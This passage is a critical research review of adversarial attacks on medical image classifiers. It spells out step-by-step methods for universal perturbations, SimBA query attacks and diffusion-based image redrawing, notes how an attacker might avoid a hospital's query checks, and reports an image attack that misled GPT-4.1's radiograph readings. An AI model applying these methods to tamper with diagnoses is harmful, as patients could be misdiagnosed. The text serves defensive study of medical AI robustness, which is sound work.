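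Pre-training both the attacker's network and the target on photographs made the attack much stronger, even when their architectures differed. When only one of them was pre-trained this way, the target's AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.65. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks pre-trained on photographs retain some of the same features and so draw similar boundaries between classes. This matters because many developers start from the same public weights, which an attacker can also download.

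Training the substitute on different patients protected the target somewhat if the two architectures matched, but made almost no difference if they didn't. Bortsova and colleagues split one dataset in half by patient, so both halves came from the same institution and were labelled by the same software. Images from another hospital would also differ in scanners, patient population and labels. Attacks would probably transfer less well in that case, but the experiment didn't test transfer between hospitals, so the size of the drop is unknown.

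Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, came closer to such a test, but their results are hard to interpret. They built attacks on a ResNet50 trained to separate COVID-19 from normal radiographs and tested them on an EfficientNet-B0 trained on the same images. At a budget of 0.01, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was 79 per cent under FGSM and 95 per cent under PGD. At 0.05 it was about 50 per cent under both, because the model classified every image as COVID-19. Oddly, ResNet50 was more accurate at this larger budget, with 68 per cent under FGSM and 85 per cent under PGD, even though the attacks were built on it. EfficientNet-B0 may simply have been sensitive to any noise of that size, and the study had no random-noise control to rule this out.

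They then tested the same images on an EfficientNet-B0 trained on a different dataset of pneumonia and normal radiographs. It classified none of the COVID-19 images as diseased, even at the smallest perturbation budget. But a pneumonia classifier might misclassify those images even without an attack, so this result is weak evidence of transfer. It is still unclear how well attacks transfer from one hospital's classifier to another's.

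An attacker may not need a substitute model. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, hid a binary message in part of each image, as hospitals sometimes do to protect patient details. On radiographs, accuracy fell substantially once the message was long or strongly embedded, though for two of the three networks this required visible noise. For each setting, they reported results for the most damaging of 81 possible positions, which a real attacker would have to guess or find by querying the target.

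### Commercial and foundation models

Recent work has moved from classifiers with a fixed list of labels to vision-language models. *When Background Matters* (2026) studies transfer attacks on medical vision-language models and attributes the attacks' success to features that different models share. If that is right, Bortsova's result on shared pre-training also matters for hospitals, because products built on one public foundation model could fail on the same altered images.

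*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a test on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old. The test used 100 chest X-rays, split evenly between normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, with a prompt telling the model to act as a radiologist. The model made serious diagnostic errors on the altered images, including on an image that it had read differently before the attack. This shows that an attacker can change a closed model's reading without access to its weights. However, the study counts any misdiagnosis as a success, so its success rate also depends on how well GPT-4.1 reads the unaltered images. A general-purpose chatbot is also a different target from a product trained and tested for radiology.

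### One pattern for most images

The attacks so far calculate a new change for every radiograph. A universal perturbation needs calculating only once, after which an attacker could add it to each image as it passes through. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, built such patterns as follows:

1. Start with a blank pattern ρ.
2. Pick a training image x and add ρ to it.
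3. If the classifier still gives its original label, use FGSM to calculate a further change for x + ρ.
4. If this extra change alters the label, add it to ρ, then shrink ρ to the size limit if necessary.
5. Continue with other images, for a maximum of 15 rounds.

In a targeted attack, the further change lowers the loss for the chosen class, and the attacker keeps the change only if the classifier then predicts that class.

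Hirano and colleagues tested two versions of COVID-Net, a public network that sorts radiographs into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. On the 231 unaltered test images, the small version was 92.6 per cent accurate and the large one 94.4 per cent. The patterns had 1 or 2 per cent of the magnitude of an average image. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, that is about 2.4 or 4.7 grey levels, and they describe both as almost imperceptible. The table shows the success rates on the test images, in per cent, for patterns with these limits on the largest pixel change.

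| Attacker's aim | Small, 1% | Small, 2% | Large, 1% | Large, 2% | Random noise, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 64.9 | 87.4 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 13.4–19.9 |
| "Normal" | 64.9 | 96.1 | 56.7 | 93.9 | 35.9–39.4 |
| "Pneumonia" | 61.9 | 98.3 | 53.2 | 98.3 | 33.8–37.7 |
| "COVID-19" | 84.0 | 100 | 92.2 | 100 | 22.9–30.3 |

When they limited the pattern's overall (Euclidean) size instead, the results at 2 per cent were much the same.

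Hirano and colleagues define the rate in the first row as the share of images labelled wrongly, but it seems to count changed labels instead. Under one type of weak random noise, it was 0.4 per cent for a model that already misread 7.4 per cent of the unaltered images. At 2 per cent, the untargeted attack made the classifier call almost everything COVID-19. The two rates there are about as high as they could go with such labelling, since 200 of the 231 patients (87 per cent) did not have the disease. The attack therefore caused mass false alarms but very few missed cases of COVID-19.

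In the targeted attacks, the small model still classified almost every COVID-19 image correctly when a 1 per cent pattern was aimed at "normal" or "pneumonia". The success rates of 62 to 65 per cent came largely from images that already belonged to the target class, plus about half of those in the other non-COVID class. A 2 per cent pattern caused nearly all the COVID-19 images to be given the attacker's chosen label.

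Hirano and colleagues also tried to make the small model more robust. In each round, they calculated ten patterns, added them to half of the training images, trained for five more epochs (passes through the data), and calculated a fresh pattern against the new weights. After five rounds, the success rate of the untargeted 2 per cent attack had fallen from 87.4 to 22.1 per cent, although the model still misread 45 per cent of the pneumonia images. For the 1 per cent attack aimed at "COVID-19", it fell from 84.0 to 16.5 per cent, close to the 13 per cent of patients who had the disease. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90 per cent. Testing with a fresh pattern is fairer than reusing the old ones. The improvement is substantial, but the test covers only universal patterns, which are more constrained than attacks tailored to each image.

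The same retraining procedure worked less well in a second study, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021). On the paediatric pneumonia images, it cut the success of an untargeted attack on Inception V3 only from 81.7 to 46.7 per cent. After retraining, the attacked network labelled most images normal. With equal numbers of healthy and sick children, that alone changes about half of the labels, so the network was still missing most of the pneumonia cases. Retraining did stop a smaller pattern designed to make the network label images "pneumonia", whose success fell from about 95 per cent to the 50 per cent expected without an attack.

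All these patterns required the classifier's weights and training images, so the 2020 paper classes them as white-box attacks. An attacker would have to rely on transfer to use one against a closed system, and the 2021 study found very little transfer. Untargeted patterns built on Inception V3 changed only about 10 per cent of labels, on average, when tested on other architectures, and targeted ones did no better than chance. A universal pattern is therefore a serious threat to a public model like COVID-Net, but these results don't show that it would work on an unknown one.

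### Learning from the target's answers

A query attack avoids the problem of transfer by working on the target itself. The most direct method is to estimate the gradient by brightening and darkening one pixel at a time:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ changes only pixel i. For a 224 by 224 image, one full gradient takes 2 × 50,176 = 100,352 queries. The zeroth-order optimisation attack (ZOO) estimates gradients this way, with several shortcuts, but can still take hundreds of thousands of queries, according to *FP-ZOO*.

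SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, doesn't estimate the gradient at all:

1. Ask the model for the probability of the correct class.
2. Pick a random direction not yet used, either a single pixel or a smooth wave across the image.
3. Add a small step in that direction and query again. Keep the change if the probability falls.
4. If it doesn't fall, subtract the step instead, and keep that change if it helps.
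5. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are orthogonal, T accepted steps of size ε produce a total change of at most ε√T. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 1,000 accepted steps produce a total change of at most 6.3, or about four grey levels per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image. The single-pixel version, however, changes each chosen value by 51 grey levels. SimBA's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of attacks that limit the change in every pixel to 8/255.

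Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50. The median attack needed 944 queries when changing single pixels and 582 when adding waves, and about 98 per cent of attacks succeeded. A DenseNet-121, the architecture common in chest X-ray work, was easier to fool. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, SimBA removed the top three labels from about 70 per cent of 50 photographs within 5,000 queries, which would have cost $7.50 per image. Later methods need fewer queries. *Square Attack* (2019), which also relies on random search, needed an average of 217 to 352 queries in one comparison on three photograph classifiers. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) uses a substitute model to choose which pixels SimBA should try, and alternates queries with transfer attacks.

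These counts come from photographs with many possible labels, so a chest X-ray classifier could need more or fewer. The nearest experiment on radiographs is in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021), which adapted SimBA to build universal patterns. The search kept a change if it lowered the classifier's total confidence in its original labels across 200 paediatric radiographs. On images not used in the search, the patterns changed 42 to 52 per cent of labels, compared with 2 to 6 per cent for random noise. Most images were then classified as pneumonia, so the attack mainly raised false alarms. Making the classifier label every image normal was harder. It worked for about 95 per cent of images on VGG16 and 65 per cent on Inception V3, but no better than random noise on ResNet50, where about half the images were normal to begin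 with.

Each trial change required 200 queries, one per image. With up to 5,000 rounds and one or two trials per round, a single pattern could take one to two million queries. Koga and Takemoto argue that the query count matters little because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any number of new patients.

### Would a hospital allow the queries?

Query limits may be a weak defence for public services. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports that some efficient attacks need tens of thousands of queries, well below commercial rate limits. In a hospital department that takes 300 chest X-rays a day, by contrast, even SimBA's median of 582 queries would equal almost two days' normal volume, all of it near-identical images of one patient. Someone checking the volume of requests should notice that, and an attack needing a million queries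 would be hopeless. However, an attacker with a private copy of the same product could make the queries elsewhere and bring only the finished image or pattern to the hospital.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that an attacker has to consider the answers to queries as well as their number, because some answers trigger a review. It proposes search methods that avoid those answers. In a triage system that sends suspicious radiographs to a doctor, query attacks that hide disease should be easier to catch than those that create false alarms. An attacker trying to hide a pneumothorax would start with a flagged image and probably trigger many more alerts before succeeding, whereas one trying to create a false alarm would start with an unflagged image and might trigger no alert until the attack worked.

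A hospital could also show only the diagnosis and withhold the probability. In Guo's comparison, attacks that used only labels needed an average of 30,000 to 123,000 queries, against fewer than 1,700 for SimBA, though Koga and Takemoto note that a later label-only method needs far fewer. They also point out that withholding probabilities deprives clinicians of information that helps them decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

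## Experiments with generated radiographs, some judged by clinicians

An attacker can use a generative model to redraw the radiograph instead of changing its pixels directly. Such a model produces images like those it was trained on, so the result should look like an ordinary chest X-ray even if the attacker has tampered with the model's inputs. The attack has no pixel budget, and the redrawn image can differ from the original almost everywhere.

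In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from people, whether or not it began as an existing image. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2 per cent of test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could cause an error. They generated new digits that the classifier misread, and human raters agreed that 88.8 per cent of them showed the intended digit. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing images.

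The raters did not see the intended digit in the other 11.2 per cent, so those attacks failed even though the classifier's answer was "wrong". A small pixel budget normally prevents this by keeping the correct label fixed. Without a budget, an altered version x′ of a radiograph with diagnosis y is adversarial only if

C(x′) ≠ y and o(x′) = y

The second condition is that the clinical reading stays unchanged. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) argues that researchers should measure how many generated images keep their label, since some probably do not.

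An experiment designed to explain classifiers, not to attack them, shows how the label can change. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a radiograph to a short list of numbers z and a decoder D rebuilds the image from it. They then moved z along the gradient of the classifier's disease score f:

x′ = D( z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z )

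A negative λ lowers the score. When the autoencoder compressed the image strongly, the heart seemed to change size along with the score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). With weaker compression, the changes were spotty and appeared unrelated to the disease. A classifier that stops reporting cardiomegaly is right in the first case, because the image now shows a smaller heart, but is probably wrong in the second. A researcher can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

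### Steering a diffusion model through its prompt

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues attacked chest X-ray classifiers with Stable Diffusion, a public model that produces images by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Compress the radiograph with Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder and add noise.
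2. Use a text encoder to turn the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology" into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The t is a placeholder with no fixed meaning.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise, guided by the embedding, and decode the result into a radiograph.
4. Run the classifier on this radiograph and calculate which change to the text encoder would make the diagnosis worse.
5. Make that change and repeat.
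6. Among the images that fool the classifier, keep the one closest to the original.

The diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed. Step 4 needs the classifier's gradients, so the attack is white-box. Pal and colleagues left black-box versions to future work, though *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a diffusion attack on photographs that needs only the classifier's decisions.

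Pal and colleagues' method closely resembles an earlier attack on breast ultrasound classifiers, which Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025) described in *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*. The earlier attack added only a little noise, because at low noise levels the diffusion model mainly rebuilds edges and fine texture and leaves larger structures unchanged. Pal and colleagues do not report their noise level, so it is hard to know whether their attack produced new anatomical variation or mostly altered texture.

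They tested three networks on two tasks, detecting atelectasis and recognising 15 diseases at once. In the multi-disease task, an attack succeeded if the classifier missed every disease in the original label, whatever else it reported. The table gives AUROC.

| Task | Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.7931 | 0.7561 | 0.6777 |
| | FGSM | 0.4986 | 0.7327 | 0.6494 |
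| | PGD | 0.4531 | 0.7451 | 0.6625 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.4496 | 0.6894 | 0.5337 |
| | Diffusion | 0.3885 | 0.5646 | 0.4032 |
| Multi-disease | None | 0.8319 | 0.7810 | 0.7989 |
| | FGSM | 0.5230 | 0.5164 | 0.5232 |
| | PGD | 0.5641 | 0.5027 | 0.4959 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.5373 | 0.5380 | 0.5080 |
| | Diffusion | 0.4878 | 0.4531 | 0.4441 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every column. Its images were also the most similar to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.908, compared with 0.812 for PGD and 0.516 for FGSM.

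However, the pixel attacks were surprisingly weak. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis by only 0.011, and even FGSM did slightly more damage. By contrast, in the experiments by Finlayson and Ma, PGD left pneumothorax classifiers with almost no correct answers. Pal and colleagues do not report the budgets for FGSM and PGD, so the comparison does not show that attacking through a diffusion model works better than a well-tuned pixel attack.

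It is also unclear which images were used for the atelectasis results. The paper describes evaluating only successful attacks, meaning those that move the score across 0.5 in the wrong direction. If every image had met that condition, every diseased image would score below every healthy one, and AUROC would be 0. The reported values are between 0.39 and 0.56, so the evaluation must have included many failed attacks. If the attack succeeds on a share s of diseased images and the same share of healthy ones, at least s² of the pairs of diseased and healthy images are in the wrong order, so AUROC is at most 1 − s². The success rate is therefore at most 78 per cent for the DenseNet and 66 per cent for the ResNet.

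### Damage from regeneration alone

Redrawing a radiograph can cause a classifier to make errors even without an attack. A proper control would pass each image through the same autoencoder and diffusion model with an ordinary prompt, then measure AUROC again. Pal and colleagues did not report this control, although each search already produces such an image on its first pass, before any update to the text encoder.

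Other experiments suggest what the control would have shown. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) passed 1,000 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without adding noise. For most findings, TorchXRayVision's DenseNet did about as well on the reconstructions as on the originals. Its AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.881 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions, the largest loss. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) also reported no significant difference between classifying reconstructions and classifying originals across four medical datasets. The autoencoder alone therefore can't explain the fall of 0.33 to 0.35 in the multi-disease task.

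The noise could do more harm. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) used a diffusion model to redraw small crops of unattacked mammograms, then used a fixed classifier to predict whether each lesion was malignant. A higher strength means more noise and more redrawing. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure the difference between two images, so a lower score means they are more similar.

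| Strength | LPIPS | Structural similarity | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.866 | +0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.468 | 0.591 | −0.062 |
| 0.35 | 0.526 | 0.501 | −0.166 |
| 0.50 | 0.584 | 0.408 | −0.227 |
| 0.70 | 0.651 | 0.342 | −0.292 |

At strength 0.5, the AUROC for masses, one of the two lesion types, was 0.461, which is below chance. Someone who saw only that figure could easily mistake it for a successful attack.

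Pal's attacked radiographs had an LPIPS of 0.167 and a structural similarity of 0.908. By both measures, they were closer to their originals than the mammograms regenerated at the lightest setting were to theirs. AUROC did not fall for those mammograms, so regeneration alone probably explains little of the drop for Pal's radiographs. The comparison is indirect because the images, diffusion models and classifiers all differed.

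The control matters more for a study that counts changed diagnoses. Even at strength 0.05, about 27 per cent of the mammogram classifier's predictions changed, although its AUROC did not. Bertrand and Cardei attribute such changes to borderline cases. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that their own autoencoder lowered the average score of diseased radiographs by 0.12 before they had shifted anything. That drop would take a score from 0.60 to 0.48, so a study with a threshold of 0.50 would count the disease as hidden.

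### One clinician's reading

Pal and colleagues also had a clinician read the attacked radiographs. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of the atelectasis images and 73.8 per cent of the multi-disease images, though the second figure appears only in the paper's abstract. By this clinician's reading, about a quarter of the multi-disease images were not adversarial examples, because their diagnosis had changed, and a classifier that changed its answer on one of them may have been right.

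A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take a classifier with AUROC A that always follows the visible disease, and suppose that redrawing makes a share c of the diseased images look healthy and the same share of the healthy ones look diseased. Scored against the old labels, its AUROC becomes

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2c)

With the EfficientNet's AUROC of 0.7989 and c = 0.262, this gives 0.64. The reported AUROC was 0.4441, so changes in the visible disease could explain much of the drop but not all of it. The attack seems to have fooled the classifier, though by less than the raw AUROC suggests. For atelectasis, where c = 0.041, the correction is very small.

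These results come from one clinician and an unstated number of images. The 95.9 per cent could be 47 out of 49 or 940 out of 980, and with 49 images the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent. The paper also does not report whether the clinician saw the original beside the altered version. Seeing them together might encourage the same answer for both. The paper does not measure how often the clinician would change a diagnosis when shown the same unaltered radiograph again. If that happens often, some of the 26.2 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency.

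*Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018) used a generative model to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms, which three radiologists then read. At the lower of two resolutions, the radiologist who had detected cancer best on the original images saw their AUROC fall from 0.85 to 0.63, while the others' hardly changed (0.67 to 0.69 and 0.75 to 0.77). The drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but a study with only one of these readers could have found a large drop or none, depending on the reader. An unchanged reading may therefore mean that the disease is still there, or that the reader would have missed it anyway.

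Song and colleagues had five people label each generated digit and took the majority answer. When they tested this procedure on unaltered digits, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time. A radiograph study could do the same with several radiologists who don't know which images are original, redrawn or attacked. Pal and colleagues call for more readers and a formal measure of agreement between them.

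### Defences against the redrawn images

Pal and colleagues tried three defences: smoothing the images, compressing them as JPEG files, and adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. They tried adversarial training with 50 and 75 per cent attacked images. The undefended scores match those of the EfficientNet in the multi-disease task, which had an AUROC of 0.7989 without an attack.

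| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | JPEG | Training, 50% | Training, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Diffusion | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

Smoothing and compression barely helped. Training on a set in which 75 per cent of the images were attacked recovered about a quarter of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack, which left the classifier only slightly better than chance.

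Pal and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that defences designed for pixel noise may fail on diffusion images because the changes are part of the picture and not a separate layer of noise. Smoothing barely helped against either the diffusion attack or FGSM, raising AUROC by 0.014 and 0.013 respectively. The gains from adversarial training were also similar for the diffusion, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. AUROC with the defences was lowest under the diffusion attack mainly because it was already lowest without them.

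The paper doesn't make clear whether the attack was rerun against each defence. If the tests reused images made for the undefended classifier, an attacker who knew about the retraining could probably push AUROC below 0.5362. The paper also gives no AUROC for the defended classifiers on clean images, so we can't tell how much each defence reduces performance on them.

### CoRPA: radiographs generated from altered reports

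*CoRPA* (Concept-based Report Perturbation Attack; Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) edits the radiologist's report instead of the radiograph. A text-to-image model then generates a new radiograph from the edited report. The model does not use the original image, so the new one may not resemble the same patient.

A consultant radiologist first listed phrases that indicate each of six labels: healthy, cancer, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax. Rafferty and colleagues grouped the phrases into 17 clinical concepts. Pleural effusion, for example, has four: effusion, fluid, the meniscus sign (the curved upper edge of the fluid) and a blunted costophrenic angle (the normally sharp corner at the base of the lung). The attack then has four steps:

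1. Record which of the 17 concepts appear in a report, ignoring negated mentions.
2. Change the list at random, either within the disease or by adding concepts from another one.
3. Edit the report to match, using sentences from other reports.
4. Generate a radiograph from the edited text with a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to MIMIC-CXR.

A change within a disease, which the paper calls "inter-class", might replace "fluid" with "meniscus sign", so the patient still has an effusion. A change across diseases might add "infection", so the new image should show both effusion and pneumonia. Each of the 3,590 test reports produced four images, 14,360 in all. "Healthy" and cardiomegaly have only one concept each, so all four changes to a report with either label were across diseases. Reports with these labels made up 61 per cent of the total, and the rest had two changes of each kind.

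Rafferty and colleagues tested seven networks. The last two columns give the share of generated images that they counted as errors.

| Network | AUROC, original images | AUROC, generated images | Errors, within disease | Errors, across diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.813 | 0.539 | 0.385 | 0.855 |
| ResNet101 | 0.817 | 0.537 | 0.433 | 0.860 |
| ResNeXt101 | 0.831 | 0.539 | 0.554 | 0.885 |
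| DenseNet161 | 0.843 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.886 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.693 | 0.526 | 0.430 | 0.902 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.653 | 0.532 | 0.419 | 0.900 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.848 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.889 |
| Mean | | | 0.473 | 0.882 |

CoRPA is closer to a stress test with synthetic patients than to the other attacks described so far. It uses no information from the classifier (no gradients, queries or substitute model) and doesn't search for an image that causes an error.

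### What CoRPA counts as an error

Adding a second disease to an image changes its correct label, so the result is not an adversarial example of the first disease. Rafferty and colleagues argue that such images imitate misdiagnosis by radiologists. But when a radiologist wrongly writes "pneumonia", the patient's radiograph stays the same, whereas CoRPA's generator is supposed to draw the pneumonia, which would make the altered report correct. A classifier that misses it makes the kind of ordinary error that any test set can reveal.

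The scoring rule adds to the problem because, for changes across diseases, a classifier is correct only if the original and added labels are its two highest-scoring classes, in either order. Six classes form 15 possible pairs, so a classifier that ranked them at random would fail 93 per cent of the time. The reported failure rate of 88.2 per cent is not much better. A classifier that ranked the added disease first and the original one third would count as wrong even though it had found both.

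The rule makes least sense for healthy patients, who account for 6,480 of the 11,568 images with changes across diseases (56 per cent). If the added disease is pneumonia, the classifier must rank "healthy" and "pneumonia" as its top two, even though CoRPA's own labelling method removes the "healthy" label as soon as a report mentions any disease. A classifier that correctly detected pneumonia and ranked "healthy" last would fail, so a perfect classifier could be marked wrong on more than half of these images. The edited report may also describe both clear lungs and pneumonia, which gives the generator contradictory instructions.

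Changes within a disease are a fairer test because the label should stay the same. But Rafferty and colleagues report the 47.3 per cent error rate without saying how often the networks misclassified the original images by the same rule. The networks must have made some errors on the originals too, since their AUROC for cancer there was between 0.62 and 0.74.

They also generated no images from unaltered reports, and no clinician read the generated ones. This gap is more serious than in Pal's study, because a text-to-image model can fail to draw the disease. Chambon and colleagues used several versions of Stable Diffusion to generate chest X-rays with and without a pleural effusion, 50 of each, and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. The classifier's AUROC was 0.51 on images from the original model. It rose to 0.98 after one way of fine-tuning the model on radiographs, but was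 0.46 after another. CoRPA's generator was trained on far more radiographs, but it had to depict subtler findings described in longer text.

On CoRPA's images, all seven networks had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.59 for each of the five diseases. The networks could be failing to recognise disease in unfamiliar images, but scores this low could also occur if many of the images didn't show the disease. Testing the networks on radiographs generated from the unedited reports, and having a few radiologists read the same images, would help to separate these explanations.

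Rafferty and colleagues also conclude that resistance to ordinary attacks does not carry over to clinical ones. The three networks with the most errors on CoRPA's images were also the three that best resisted SimBA, the query attack. However, the seven networks' overall error rates ranged only from 76.1 to 82.2 per cent, and more than four-fifths of the images fell under the top-two rule. The ranking may therefore reflect which class each network puts second more than its robustness.

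## Retraining experiments: adversarial training and certified smoothing

Hirano retrained classifiers against universal patterns and Pal against redrawn radiographs, both using versions of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images with correct labels. In the standard version, developers generate new attacks throughout training, because a change that once fooled the classifier may stop working as its weights change.

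### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel

The inner maximum is the white-box attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, did this for the paediatric pneumonia images with a budget of 3/255. One training step works like this:

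1. Take a batch of labelled radiographs.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each image, moving every pixel by 0.3/255 per step.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the altered images and attack the next batch with the new weights.

Each of the seven attack steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so this method takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. Seven steps can move a pixel by at most 2.1/255 from where it started, so many of the training attacks probably didn't use the full perturbation budget. More steps would make the attacks stronger but lengthen training.

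Adversarial training changes which pixels are worth using in the linear classifier from the white-box section. The inner maximum has an exact solution for this classifier. The attacker lowers a diseased image's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and raises a healthy image's score by the same amount. Suppose a pixel is brighter by d, on average, in diseased images. A weight of size w on that pixel widens the average gap between diseased and healthy scores by wd, but an attack on both groups narrows it by 2εw. Under attack, the pixel is therefore worth using only if d is greater than 2ε, which is eight grey levels for a budget of 4/255.

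Adversarial training pushes the classifier to ignore small differences in pixel values, even though they contain real evidence about the disease. This is one reason adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images.

### The price on clean images

Rodriguez and colleagues retrained four ResNets of different depths and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD. The paper states the attack budget as 10, evidently in grey levels, so it was about three times the training budget. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

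| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 97.43 | 94.01 | 82.14 |
| ResNet-20 | 97.46 | 88.27 | 74.05 |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41 | 84.92 | 72.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90 | 89.90 | 61.11 |

At this budget, the retrained networks were more than 60 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ones. But retraining raised ResNet-32's error rate on clean images from 2.6 to 15.1 per cent, and a hospital would face that higher rate even if no one ever attacked the system. ResNet-50's 61 per cent accuracy is only about 11 points better than that of a program that labelled every image pneumonia. Such a program would score about 50 per cent under any attack, because the attacked set had about 150 images from each of two classes.

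The study also provides evidence on whether oversized networks cause the problem, which Ma and colleagues suggested but did not test. Without retraining, a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT kept 88 per cent accuracy under PGD at 1/255, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.8 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore advise hospitals that lack the resources for a defence to choose the simplest network that performs well enough. This is stronger evidence for Ma's idea than Ma's paper offers, but CBR-LargeT is shallow rather than small. Its filters double from 32 at each layer, giving it about 8.5 million weights, slightly more than a DenseNet-121. The advantage may come from its shallow depth or its lack of skip connections (shortcuts that let a signal bypass some layers). Rodriguez and colleagues did not retrain CBR-LargeT, so we don't know whether it would also have been the best network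 after adversarial training.

### The 2020 comparison on CheXpert

Most early work on defences dealt with classifiers that choose one label per image. In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested networks that score six CheXpert labels at once: no finding, atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. They compared five gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. Attacks aimed at chosen labels worked badly, and the researchers thought these might be too weak or unsuited to a classifier with several labels.

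For adversarial training, they used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 and combined the losses on clean and attacked images:

0.6 × L(clean) + 0.4 × L(attacked)

They also trained the network on clean images alone for six epochs beforehand. The other defence, pixel deflection, needs no training. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then smooths the image to remove the resulting specks.

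The table shows the average AUROC of a DenseNet-121 with each defence. Without a defence or an attack, the network's average AUROC was 0.878. The attacks on pixel deflection had a budget of 4/255, and the attacks on the retrained network seem to have had the same budget.

| Defence | Network used to build the attack | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The retrained network | 0.876 | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.804 |
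| Adversarial training | The undefended network | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.817 |
| Pixel deflection | The undefended network | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.688 | 0.681 |

Adversarial training barely reduced performance on clean images here, unlike in Rodriguez's study. One likely reason is that clean images made up more than half of the training loss, whereas Rodriguez's formula uses only attacked images. AUROC can also stay the same when accuracy at a fixed threshold falls.

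Pixel deflection looks stable under attack mainly because it had already lowered AUROC by 0.175 on clean images. PGD lowered it by only another 0.015.

Retraining failed against large changes, and the retrained network's AUROC fell sharply as the budget grew. Rao and colleagues suggest that a network trained on changes of one size may not resist changes of another. They proposed applying pixel deflection to each image before passing it to the retrained network. This combination did worse than retraining alone below a budget of about 0.03 (7.7 grey levels) but better above it, and its AUROC stayed steady as the budget rose.

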